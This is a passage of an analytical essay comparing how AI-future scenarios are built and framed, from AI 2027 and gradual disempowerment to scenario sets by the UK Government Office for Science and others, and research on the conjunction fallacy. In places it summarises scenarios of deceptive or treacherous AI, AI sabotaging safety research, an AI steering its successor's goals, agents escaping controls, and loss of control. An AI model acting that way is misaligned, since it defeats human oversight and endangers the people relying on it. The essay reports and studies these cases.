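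A stranger argument is that the best use of matter and energy might produce a thousand times more value than other likely uses. A civilisation that missed it would then score near zero, however pleasant it was to live in. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about this. In one survey they cite, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which hints that a few experiences are far more intense than the rest. Research on perception suggests the opposite, because sensations of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus.

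They think clustering is doubtful even if one of these arguments succeeds, because groups with different values may divide the future among themselves. If half of the resources went to people who used them as well as possible and half to people who wasted them, the result would be worth about half of the best future. They also point out that anyone unsure which theory of value is correct should usually expect how good futures are to vary across a range rather than fall into two clusters.

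### Is maxipok good enough as a rule of thumb?

Commenters raised several objections to *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. One thought that dividing the future among very many groups would support clustering, because their good and bad choices would average out and most surviving futures would have a similar total value. Surviving until the division would then matter most. This works if the groups choose their values independently, but their mistakes wouldn't cancel out if one ideology, or one company's AI, had shaped most of them.

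Another commenter objected that maxipok is a heuristic, so nobody should expect it to be right every time. Bostrom called it at best "a rule of thumb". The commenter proposed a weaker form of clustering, in which most permanent arrangements that make the future worse leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could have had. Such arrangements already count as existential catastrophes, and a few milder exceptions would not make the rule useless.

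The world-government example does not refute this weaker claim, because MacAskill and Assadi invented its 5 percent loss. They show that maxipok can fail, but how often it fails depends on how many lasting arrangements are only mildly bad, which nobody knows. Maxipok also has a practical advantage. One participant in the same discussion pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should last.

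A mediocre future could also be permanent, which weakens the argument from irreversibility. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by making exact copies of themselves and checking the copies against stored originals. A dictator who was secure for only ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and if AGI arrived during those years, he might never have to leave. MacAskill and Assadi think the world is at least as likely to enter some nearly permanent state this century as humanity is to go extinct. If they are right, people who care about irreversible mistakes should worry about more than the catastrophes that maxipok covers.

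Beckstead (2013) made a similar point much earlier in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. He accepted that humanity's long-term potential matters enormously, but argued that preventing existential catastrophe is only one of many ways to affect it.

### Two forecasts with the same labels

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for Forethought, MacAskill describes improving the futures in which people survive as a complement to preventing catastrophe. He is concerned that humanity could survive and still achieve only a small part of what was possible.

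Suppose two forecasters, Ines and Tomas, both give bad AI futures a 20 percent chance and good ones an 80 percent chance. On a scale where a bad future is worth 0 and the best possible one is worth 100, Ines thinks every good future is worth 90. Tomas sees a 10 percent chance of a good future worth 90 and a 70 percent chance of one worth only 30.

| | Bad (0) | Middling (30) | Very good (90) | Expected value |
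|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0.8 × 90 = 72 |
| Tomas | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.7 × 30 + 0.1 × 90 = 30 |

A newspaper could accurately report both forecasts as "80 percent good", although Tomas expects less than half as much value as Ines. Their answers would also match in a survey that covered only the chance of a bad outcome.

Ines and Tomas might well disagree about what to do. Removing the 20 percent danger, while keeping the relative chances of the good futures the same, would raise Ines's expected value by 18, to 90, but Tomas's by only 7.5, to 37.5. Leaving the danger alone and making Tomas's middling futures as good as his best ones would raise his expected value by 42, to 72. Ines sees no middling futures to improve, so for her the danger is nearly the whole problem.

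This doesn't mean Tomas should ignore the danger. Preventing a particular disaster may be much easier than improving an entire civilisation, and people who try to improve one may make it worse. But someone who hears futures described only as "good" or "bad" wouldn't know to ask Tomas whether he thinks preventing disaster is easier than improving civilisation.

### Good for whom?

A single score for a whole future doesn't show who gets what. A score of 30 could describe a world in which everybody gets 30, or one in which a third of the people get 90 and the rest get nothing. Cave and Dihal's pairs of hopes and fears have the same ambiguity. Dominance is a hope for those who would dominate and a threat to everybody else. When a warehouse replaces its packers with robots, the owner may gain ease while the packers become obsolete.

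*Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata* re-examines the eight hopes and fears in terms of gender, which might matter for a hope such as gratification. In a story about a man who buys a mechanical wife built to adore him, the man gets what he desires, but a woman reading it may wonder what place it leaves for her.

Animals can also gain or lose from AI futures. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay for animal welfare advocates, argues that factory farming would not persist in a world with transformative AI. If it did persist, people could live long and happy lives while billions of animals suffered as they do now, and whether that future was good would depend on whose lives one counted.

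This objection applies more strongly to "good" than to "bad". Human extinction leaves no group better off, which helps to explain why rivals might cooperate to avoid it. A future sorted as good can treat people very differently, since the survivors could include both a ruling committee and the people it rules. Even some outcomes that Bostrom would call catastrophes have winners, such as the dictator in a permanent dictatorship.

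### Decline without a disaster

*AI 2027* splits into two futures at a committee vote. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could lose control without such a moment. They argue that economies, cultures and governments have served human interests partly because they needed human beings. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have some reason to keep the public content even when elections are weak.

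AI could remove governments' and companies' need for people one task at a time. A government that collected most of its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' work and could more easily ignore them. Companies that sold mainly to other automated companies would lose money if they put human customers first. These changes could reinforce one another. Firms could use their growing economic power to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws could make it easier to replace more people. This could happen without any AI plotting a takeover, and each decision could look sensible to whoever made it. Eventually people might have too little influence to reverse the process.

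Studies of existential risk often look for a distinct event and a clear path from it to disaster. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that catastrophe may also come from interactions among social, cultural and natural processes, many of which would not seem to deserve attention as global risks on their own.

Gradual disempowerment still counts as a bad future. Kulveit and colleagues think that a permanent loss of human influence would be an existential catastrophe, so someone following maxipok would try to prevent it too. But their argument is harder to reconcile with stories in which a single choice decides the outcome. Readers who have learned to watch for a sinister AI and a decisive vote may be reassured when neither appears. People living through the decline would also find it hard to tell whether they were in the good ending or the bad one, particularly if they were getting richer.

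The argument depends on human bargaining power falling faster than people can protect it by other means. Voters could tax AI companies and write protections into law while they still had influence, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such protections would last once the people they served had lost their economic and political weight. Many institutions already protect people whose labour nobody needs, such as pensioners, but pensioners are a weak counterexample because they vote and have working relatives.

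### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both of Princeton University, reject the premise shared by the endings of *AI 2027*. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, also published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because organisations must change how they work and a system that performs well in a test may be unreliable in use. AI might eventually automate most of today's cognitive tasks, but people would still have work, including controlling the AI systems and deciding how to use them.

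In both endings of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives within a few years. A reader who takes the slowdown ending as the optimistic view of AI has already accepted that timeline, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject. The future they describe doesn't fit neatly into good or bad, because it could include large benefits, serious accidents and badly distributed wealth, much as the industrial age did.

The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can manage the risks by controlling AI systems without aligning them. It also objects to setting some dangers aside as "speculative".

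At a workshop in July 2025, some people from the two sides spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. That November they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk. It defines "strong AGI" as systems that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, while being faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world would not be normal if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

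Kapoor and colleagues also agree that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team agrees "only barely". Between the release of *AI 2027* and the joint article, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. Both sides thought it possible that AI would match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029.

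Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* mainly about what limits progress. *AI 2027* predicts a dramatic acceleration once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI can't be built in a laboratory alone, because it would need feedback from use in the real world, which takes time. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems start to improve themselves.

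Despite this, they support many of the same policies, including independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They all agree that alignment remains unsolved, that today's AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that a secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous. A government could act on these points without deciding whose future is more likely, or whether it will be good or bad.

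The agreement makes the larger dispute harder to settle. If both sides expect roughly the same next few years, events in those years will be weak evidence for either view. Kapoor and colleagues recognise this and call for new measurements that could distinguish the two futures before either arrives.

### Sorting by speed

Their dispute has produced another pair of futures that differ in how quickly AI changes the world. O'Reilly, a publisher of technical books, asks whether AI will be an "economic singularity" or a normal technology. In the economic singularity, AI becomes able to do most of today's cognitive work and transforms the economy within the decade. If AI is a normal technology, businesses take decades to adopt it fully and much of the current investment may be wasted.

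Neither future is good or bad by definition. The fast one could bring cures for diseases but also move income from workers to the owners of capital, as O'Reilly expects. The slow one might spare people a sudden loss of work but delay the cures. Two readers who both expect the economic singularity can therefore disagree about how dangerous it is.

A pair of scenarios that differ in speed also gives people something to check fairly early. O'Reilly suggests that widespread job losses across many industries and data centres that stay busy for years would point to the singularity, while businesses reporting measurable but ordinary returns would point to normal technology. Signs that a future will turn out well are much harder to find, especially in a story like *AI 2027*, where a treacherous AI behaves helpfully until it is sure of winning.

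Sorting AI futures by speed can still group different kinds of futures together. *The future will be weirder than that* claims that only two futures are plausible, one in which AI progress slows down and one in which superintelligence makes the world radically strange. The slow category includes both slowdowns caused by a natural limit on the technology and those caused by a deliberate decision to stop. Someone deciding whether to campaign for a halt needs to distinguish the two, because a natural limit would make the campaign unnecessary.

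O'Reilly also doubts its own two scenarios and considers something in between most likely, with AI reaching general ability in coding, text and video while remaining a normal technology for physical tasks. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* is hard to find. A middle position is easier to take on the speed of economic change, which can vary by industry, than on whether automated research would lead to superintelligence, since it either would or wouldn't.

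A writer could distinguish futures by both speed and value, which gives four combinations: fast and good, fast and bad, slow and good, and slow and bad. Some scenario planners build sets of four this way.

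## How do studies with more than two scenarios choose their futures?

Planners use the term "two-axis method" for combining two questions, each with two possible answers, to produce four futures. With more questions, or more answers to each, the number of possible futures quickly reaches the hundreds. Authors then have to choose a few, and their choice affects how dangerous AI looks to people who read only the published futures.

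### The two-axis method

A team first chooses a subject and a date. It lists the driving forces, meaning anything that could affect the subject by then, and picks the two that are most important and most uncertain. It then chooses two extreme outcomes for each of these forces, draws the forces as crossing lines, and writes one story for each of the four quadrants. A force that matters but is easy to predict, such as the ageing of a population, goes into every story.

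Shapiro applies the method to generative AI in the media business, where his long list of unknowns includes whether audiences will accept the technology and whether legal disputes will slow it down. O'Reilly's *Scenario planning for AI and the jobless future* recommends the method to people who must plan before anyone knows whether AI will destroy more jobs than it creates.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) builds its four scenarios from two forces. According to Zee News' *AI could reshape jobs globally by 2030, asserts WEF white paper*, these are the advance of AI and how ready workers are for it.

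| | Workers mostly ready | Workers mostly unready |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid AI progress | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement |
| Slower AI progress | Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress |

Two axes make a set of scenarios easy to remember, but only those two factors distinguish one scenario from another. Any of these four stories could include a war or an AI monopoly, for example. Someone who thought the main question about AI was whether people could control it would need different axes.

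### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis can handle more than two forces. Researchers list the parameters that matter, give each a few possible states, and remove combinations that don't make sense. They then select a few of the remaining combinations as scenarios.

Suppose the grid company wants scenarios for 2035. It chooses six parameters: the reliability of its AI system, the freedom the regulator allows it, the number of operators on shift, the frequency of heatwaves, the threat of cyberattack and public trust. Each parameter can be low, medium or high, so there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations.

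The company can test the states in pairs instead of reading all 729 combinations. Six parameters form 15 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of states, so there are 135 checks. For example, if the regulator forbids the system to act alone, the control room can't be empty. Ruling out that pair of states removes 81 of the 729 combinations, because the other four parameters could each have taken any of their three states.

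If 100 combinations pass the consistency test and the company publishes five, those five are less than 1 percent of the original 729. There are about 75 million ways to pick five from 100, and the test can't choose among them, so somebody has to decide what the set is for.

### Ten endings from nine questions

The Centre for Future Generations published *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* in July 2025, with five scenarios and two endings for each. The authors built the set by morphological analysis rather than the two-axis method, although a figure arranges the scenarios along two axes. One axis is the speed of AI progress, and the other is the concentration of AI development, from many competing developers to one dominant one.

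They began with 25 parameters that could change a major decision, such as where to invest billions. They wanted parameters that didn't cause one another, so they dropped those they considered mainly causes of the rest, such as a public backlash, and those they considered mainly effects, such as job losses. The nine they kept cover four subjects:

- What AI can do: whether it works as an economically useful agent, and whether it can automate AI research.
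- Whether it is safe: whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse, and whether a method of alignment works even on systems too capable for people to check.
- Who is ahead: whether America's lead over China is under a year, whether one developer leads everyone by at least a year, and whether powerful open-weight models exist, which anyone can download and run.
- What governments do: whether the United States and China are racing, and whether a binding international agreement limits AI development.

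Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The Centre for Future Generations describes four rules for discarding some of them. It excluded futures with a US–China race but no automated AI research, because governments would have less reason to treat AI as a security priority without that research. It dropped futures with neither automated research nor reliable alignment, because misalignment matters less in weaker systems. It also excluded futures with both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, unless they included an international agreement, and futures in which powerful open-weight models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale.

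These four rules alone would leave 210 combinations. The team narrowed these further, mostly by grouping similar futures into about ten, a number it thought readers could manage.

Two of the rules remove plausible futures. The team left out a future with harmless open-weight models "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse gives policymakers more to prepare for. A reader who doesn't know this might conclude that powerful open models always lead to trouble. The rule about front-runners seems to assume that the front-runner is American. If a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone, America's lead would also be "less than 1 year", so both definitions would hold. The rule therefore discards a future in which China is well ahead, the outcome opponents of a pause fear in *AI 2027*.

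The team wrote its narratives year by year and found that several began the same way. It gave these a shared opening, which produced five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off) that each split in two. In the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the web version of the study, Plateau splits in 2027, when the fictional company FrontierAI trains a model with five times more computing power than any public model.

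In the ending "A bright winter", the new model is only slightly better. AI shares crash, but cheap and useful tools keep spreading and people have time to adapt. In "Decentralised mayhem", the model is a breakthrough. A rival releases an open-weight system that is nearly as good, and a research collective removes the system's safeguards that December. Hackers then use it to attack retailers, shipping networks and local governments.

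Someone who reads only the Plateau story gets one hopeful ending and one frightening one, much like a reader of *AI 2027*. But a technical result determines which ending follows in Plateau, whereas a committee decides in *AI 2027*, so Plateau suggests less about what anyone should have done.

The Centre for Future Generations changed its selection in response to comments on its drafts from twenty outside experts. It had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some of the experts suggested a long, tense rivalry instead, so the team gave the Arms Race scenario both endings. The team also added an ending to the Take-off scenario in which AI development is spread more widely around the world, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek had produced strong open-weight models.

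### Five futures for the British government

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives officials five scenarios for testing their policies. It updates the office's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which came out of a 2023 exercise with more than 70 experts. For that earlier report, the office identified five uncertainties with two extremes each, which made 32 possible combinations. It tested each outcome against every other and shortlisted 13 combinations. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

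The 2026 edition has six uncertainties, because the office separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use AI. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. Higher scores mean more capable AI, wider access to the best models, better security, more adoption, more job losses and more cooperation between countries.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
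|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations. The Government Office for Science kept many themes from its earlier scenarios but rewrote the evidence and the stories, using desk research, workshops with government departments, and outside reviewers. Its sources included data from METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own. The office cautions that these measurements come largely from structured work such as programming and are less informative about messier jobs.

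Augmented Growth is the only entirely new scenario. In it, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, but people stay involved, new jobs appear and the economy booms. The office added it to give "a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities". Its inclusion doesn't show that a hopeful future is likely, and the same is true of the slowdown ending in *AI 2027*.

Take-Off absorbed two older scenarios, AI on a Knife Edge and Unpredictable Advanced AI. Knife Edge had scored 4 for safety, while Take-Off scores 1 on the same uncertainty, now called security. In Take-Off, a deceptive AI system controls critical infrastructure while the United States and China race. It is the only scenario with a capability score above 3, so the set has no example of very rapid progress with AI under reliable control. With only one fast scenario, the set can't show whether speed causes the danger, though a reader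 could easily conclude that it does.

All five scenarios assume the British government takes no new action, so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. The Government Office for Science notes that better futures are possible with the right intervention. Someone who reads Take-Off as a prediction will therefore find it more alarming than the office intended.

### Futures chosen because people neglect them

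In March 2025, Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, brought together about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. In the resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combine five rates of AI progress with two levels of controllability and three possible numbers of leading developers (many, two or one). They select five scenarios for 2030 from the 30 combinations.

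In AI Stall, AI is barely better than in 2026. In Precarious Precipice, AI is highly capable but still short of AGI, and a sudden breakthrough remains possible. The other three scenarios involve superintelligence. Two or more powers control it in Hypercompetition, a single power controls it in Hyperpower, and nobody controls it in Rogue Superintelligence.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota preferred extreme scenarios because these are harder to deal with and governments usually neglect them. They left out futures that stop at AGI because they expected superintelligence to follow almost immediately. They also considered three of their five scenarios unlikely. They included AI Stall to mark the lower limit, and the two scenarios with controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers hope for that outcome.

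Superintelligence appears in three of the five scenarios, but the authors don't claim it has a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2030. They argue that governments should prepare even if the chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years were only 5 percent. This is a good reason to give such futures plenty of space in a national security workshop.

The intended audience also affects the choice. *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026), written for business leaders at the Wharton School, starts from recent events that point in different directions, including the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by AI agents that had escaped their controls. An executive deciding what to buy and whom to hire may reasonably want a different set of futures than an intelligence official would.

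### What the sets include

The larger sets cover several futures that *AI 2027* leaves out.

| | *AI 2027* | Centre for Future Generations | Government Office for Science | Cass-Beggs and da Mota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | No | Plateau | Slow Burn and Open Frontier, well above the 2026 level | AI Stall |
| Loss of control | Race ending | Loss of Control | Take-Off | Rogue Superintelligence |
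| Concentrated power | Slowdown ending | Silicon Blackmail | Transformation Economy, Take-Off | Hyperpower |
| War | No | Hot War | Regional conflict in the background | A risk in Hypercompetition |
| Broad benefit | Slowdown ending | A Bright Winter | Augmented Growth | Partly, in AI Stall |
| Actors beyond the US and China | Minor roles | Europe | Britain, Europe and other allies | Many countries, in the two slower scenarios |

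The word "plateau" covers very different levels of AI. In Slow Burn, progress slows only after 2028, when AI already writes nearly all computer code. In AI Stall, capabilities hardly change after 2026. Only the Canadian set includes a scenario in which AI stops improving now.

The choice of parameters matters a great deal, as the treatment of job losses shows. The Centre for Future Generations dropped job losses as a parameter because it saw them as an effect of more autonomous AI, while the Government Office for Science made them a separate uncertainty. Both teams expect AI to disrupt work, but a reader who mainly fears unemployment will find the British scenarios much more relevant.

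All three sets include loss of control and concentrated power, but this overlap is weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had worked independently. The Centre for Future Generations consulted experts including Cass-Beggs, da Mota, and Kokotajlo and Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*. Two of its other contributors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, later advised the Government Office for Science. These people may well be right, but they would tend to suggest similar futures to each team.

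### Does a larger set cure the faults of two?

When a study has three or five scenarios, readers may take the middle one for the forecast. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change in the American economy by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15 percent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

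The substantial scenario is between these, with GDP 8 percent higher by 2030 and 4 percent fewer cognitive jobs. It also matches the median answers in a survey of American adults, which makes it even more tempting to treat as a forecast. But the survey measures only what the public expects, which could be wrong. Which scenario is in the middle also depends on which ones the authors include. If they had dropped the modest scenario and added one more extreme than the rest, "extreme" would have become the middle scenario without any new evidence about AI.

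Planners can avoid this by publishing an even number of scenarios, which the two-axis method always produces. The Government Office for Science instead groups its five scenarios by whether progress slows, continues or takes off. "Continues" sounds like the natural forecast, but that group contains two scenarios, so a reader who settles on it still has to consider both an economic boom with stable employment and unemployment as high as in a recession.

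A scenario's name can also influence readers' judgment before they read the description. The Centre for Future Generations describes both Plateau endings as decentralised, but only the bad one has "decentralised" in its name. The World Economic Forum's Stalled Progress is about a skills shortage, and its description begins with steady AI progress. In Precarious Precipice, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe very high growth and falling living costs, neither of which the name suggests.

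Plainer scenario names help readers. The Government Office for Science replaced AI Disappoints with Slow Burn, explaining that AI was unlikely to disappoint permanently even if the highest capabilities took longer to arrive. It also replaced AI Wild West with Open Frontier, which covers the opportunities of open models in more detail. Publishing scores for every scenario also helps, because readers can see that Slow Burn and Transformation Economy have the same security score despite their very different tones.

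A set of scenarios can contain forecasts even if it gives no probabilities. The Government Office for Science says that likelihoods are outside its scope, yet one of its key findings is that a few companies are "expected" to keep dominating the most advanced AI. In its Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at that level. An attentive reader can infer that the office considers this part of the scenario less likely, but it would be clearer if the office said so.

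People who use published scenarios also select among them. Britain's health department wanted to study how the health system would cope with advanced AI, so it adapted the government set by treating highly capable AI as a given and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Readers who see only the department's version won't learn that two of the original five futures had slower progress. The Financial Express' *AI and 2030* said that the British scenarios were not predictions, but then used them in a list of five changes to expect from AI, which removed most of the contrast between them.

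Drawing forces as separate axes can also hide how they affect one another. In the World Economic Forum's set, workers have less time to prepare if AI advances rapidly. Suppose rapid and slower progress are equally likely, and workers turn out ready in 20 percent of the rapid futures and 80 percent of the slower ones. Supercharged Progress, in which AI advances rapidly and workers are ready, then has a 10 percent chance (0.5 × 0.2). The Age of Displacement, in which AI advances rapidly and workers are not ready, has a 40 percent chance (0.5 × 0.8). Because the two quadrants are drawn the same size, a reader might give each a 25 percent chance and be too hopeful about rapid progress.

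The Government Office for Science advises in its glossary that axes should be independent, but its own six axes interact, as an annex explains. For instance, less secure AI might eliminate fewer jobs because people would have to supervise it more closely. More capable AI might start an arms race or frighten countries into cooperating. The office also concedes that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI leads to more adoption, although laws, costs or public resistance could prevent this.

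Morphological analysis tests pairs to remove combinations that contradict themselves. But a pair that is merely improbable must be either kept or removed, and if it is kept, it looks as likely as any other. To show readers the difference, researchers would have to say how likely each combination is, which the Centre for Future Generations considered and decided against.

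## Does imagining a future in detail make it seem more likely?

Readers who get a scenario without a probability have to estimate one themselves. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people do this, mostly with elections, illnesses and crimes. They have repeatedly found that people think an event is more likely after imagining or explaining it. Adding detail to a story can also make it seem more likely, although every added detail makes it less likely to come true as written.

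### The conjunction rule

The probability that two things both happen cannot be higher than the probability of either one alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The conjunction rule says that the probability of A and B both happening can't be higher than the probability of A happening, because every future in which both happen is also a future in which A happens. The rule holds whether A causes B, makes B less likely or has nothing to do with it.

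The probability of a story is the probability of its first step, times the probability of the second step given the first, and so on. If a story has ten steps and each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole story is about 11 percent likely (0.8¹⁰). A reader could therefore be right to find every step convincing and still be badly wrong to expect the whole story.

| Chance of each step, given the ones before | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
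|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

A month-by-month account such as *AI 2027* has far more than twenty steps, so the chance that all of it comes true is tiny. The same goes for any detailed story about the future, including reassuring ones.

### How detail misleads people

The best-known test of the rule concerns a fictional woman named Linda. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 Canadian students that she was 31, single, outspoken and bright, had studied philosophy, and cared about discrimination and social justice. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, but 85 percent of the students chose it.

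Tversky and Kahneman argue that people make this mistake because they judge by how well a description fits. Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the fit. Changing the task or the participants made the mistake less common, but many people still made it. When students were asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56 percent chose the less likely one. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent rated the less likely statement as more probable.

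Some critics think the students took "probable" to mean something like "believable", as it can in everyday speech. The mistake becomes much rarer when researchers ask how many people in a group fit each description. Ambiguous wording can't explain the whole result, though it may well explain part of it.

In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman had students place a bet instead of asking them about probability. Students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up during twenty rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was another option with an extra green at the start, so it could never win unless the shorter one did. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 percent chose the longer sequence, presumably because it looked more like the results of a mostly green die.

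Scenarios rely more on causes than on resemblance, and causal links can lead people to make the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman told students that a Mr F. had been picked at random from a health survey of men. Fifty-eight percent said he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the man over 55 was instead an unrelated Mr G., only 29 percent made the equivalent mistake. The connection between age and heart attacks seems to have swayed the students.

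Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. One group ranked the likelihood of several claims about a businessman under police investigation, including that he had killed an employee. For another group, that claim said he had killed an employee to keep the employee from talking to the police. In the first group, 23 percent ranked the killing as more likely than the man being a drug addict. In the second group, 50 percent did, even though a killing with one particular motive is less likely than a killing for any reason.

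Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive makes an act seem more likely when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to the reader right away. Good scenario writers look for causes with these qualities. One example from *AI 2027* is Agent-4's wish to make the next AI system serve Agent-4's goals.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

Professionals made the same kind of mistake about world events. In July 1982, a few months after students had answered similar questions about a flood, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete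 suspension of relations that year.

| Event in 1983 | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| A flood drowns more than 1,000 people in North America; cause: an earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations; cause: an invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30 percent; cause: a dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

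These are geometric means, a kind of average that limits the influence of a few very high answers. The forecasters who read about Poland gave an average answer more than three times as high as the others did, for an event that had to be less likely, but it was still under half a percent. The experiment doesn't show that a story can make people expect something they would otherwise consider a remote possibility, and it gives little idea of how far a story would move someone who already put the danger at 20 percent.

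The difference was smaller for oil. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that anyone asked about a sharp fall in oil consumption thinks of higher prices anyway, so mentioning prices adds little. A scenario should therefore raise judged probability most when it gives a cause the reader would not have thought of.

This also allows a more charitable reading of the forecasters' answers. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question. Perhaps those asked only about diplomatic relations never thought of Poland, and would have given a higher answer if they had. In that case their 0.14 percent was too low, and the scenario reminded the other group of something relevant. The experiment shows that the two groups' answers are inconsistent, but it can't show which group was further from the correct figure, because nobody knows that figure.

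The same uncertainty applies to any claim that a scenario has exaggerated a danger. Suppose a reader's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rises from 5 to 10 percent after she reads *AI 2027*. Vivid writing may have swayed her, or she may have learned of a possibility, such as AI systems sabotaging safety research, that her estimate should already have included. To know which happened, we would need to know which parts of the story were new to her and whether they are good reasons to raise her estimate.

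Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities. They compare this to a lawyer strengthening a case by guessing at a motive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, applied the point to writing about the future in his blog post *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he invites readers to count the details their favourite futurists add to predictions. Kokotajlo and colleagues have warned readers of their scenario *AI 2027* about this bias.

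### Easy and hard to imagine

People may also judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture it, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. It is closely related to the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. These heuristics often work well because common events are usually easier to recall and imagine, but they mislead when something other than frequency, such as a film or a well-told story, makes an event easy to picture.

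In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) describes asking 97 students, before the 1976 American presidential election, to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory, though neither group had learned anything new about either candidate.

In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, the reward for a successful year. The two groups' predictions of the team's win-loss record didn't differ, possibly because students could estimate a record from past seasons, though the experiment didn't test this.

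Carroll asked some students to explain the imagined result as well as picture it, and explaining it made no further difference. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event made it seem more likely by creating causal links. Carroll's results suggest that picturing the event may be enough. If so, a scenario could raise a reader's estimate of an event's likelihood even if she doesn't follow the scenario's reasoning.

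Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, and can also affect behaviour. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, reprinted from 1985) describes research by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) in which people were asked to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. Both groups came to believe more strongly that the event they had imagined could happen to them. In the same research, homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. The subscriptions are weaker evidence that imagining an event makes it seem more likely, because imagining the service may simply have made people want it more.

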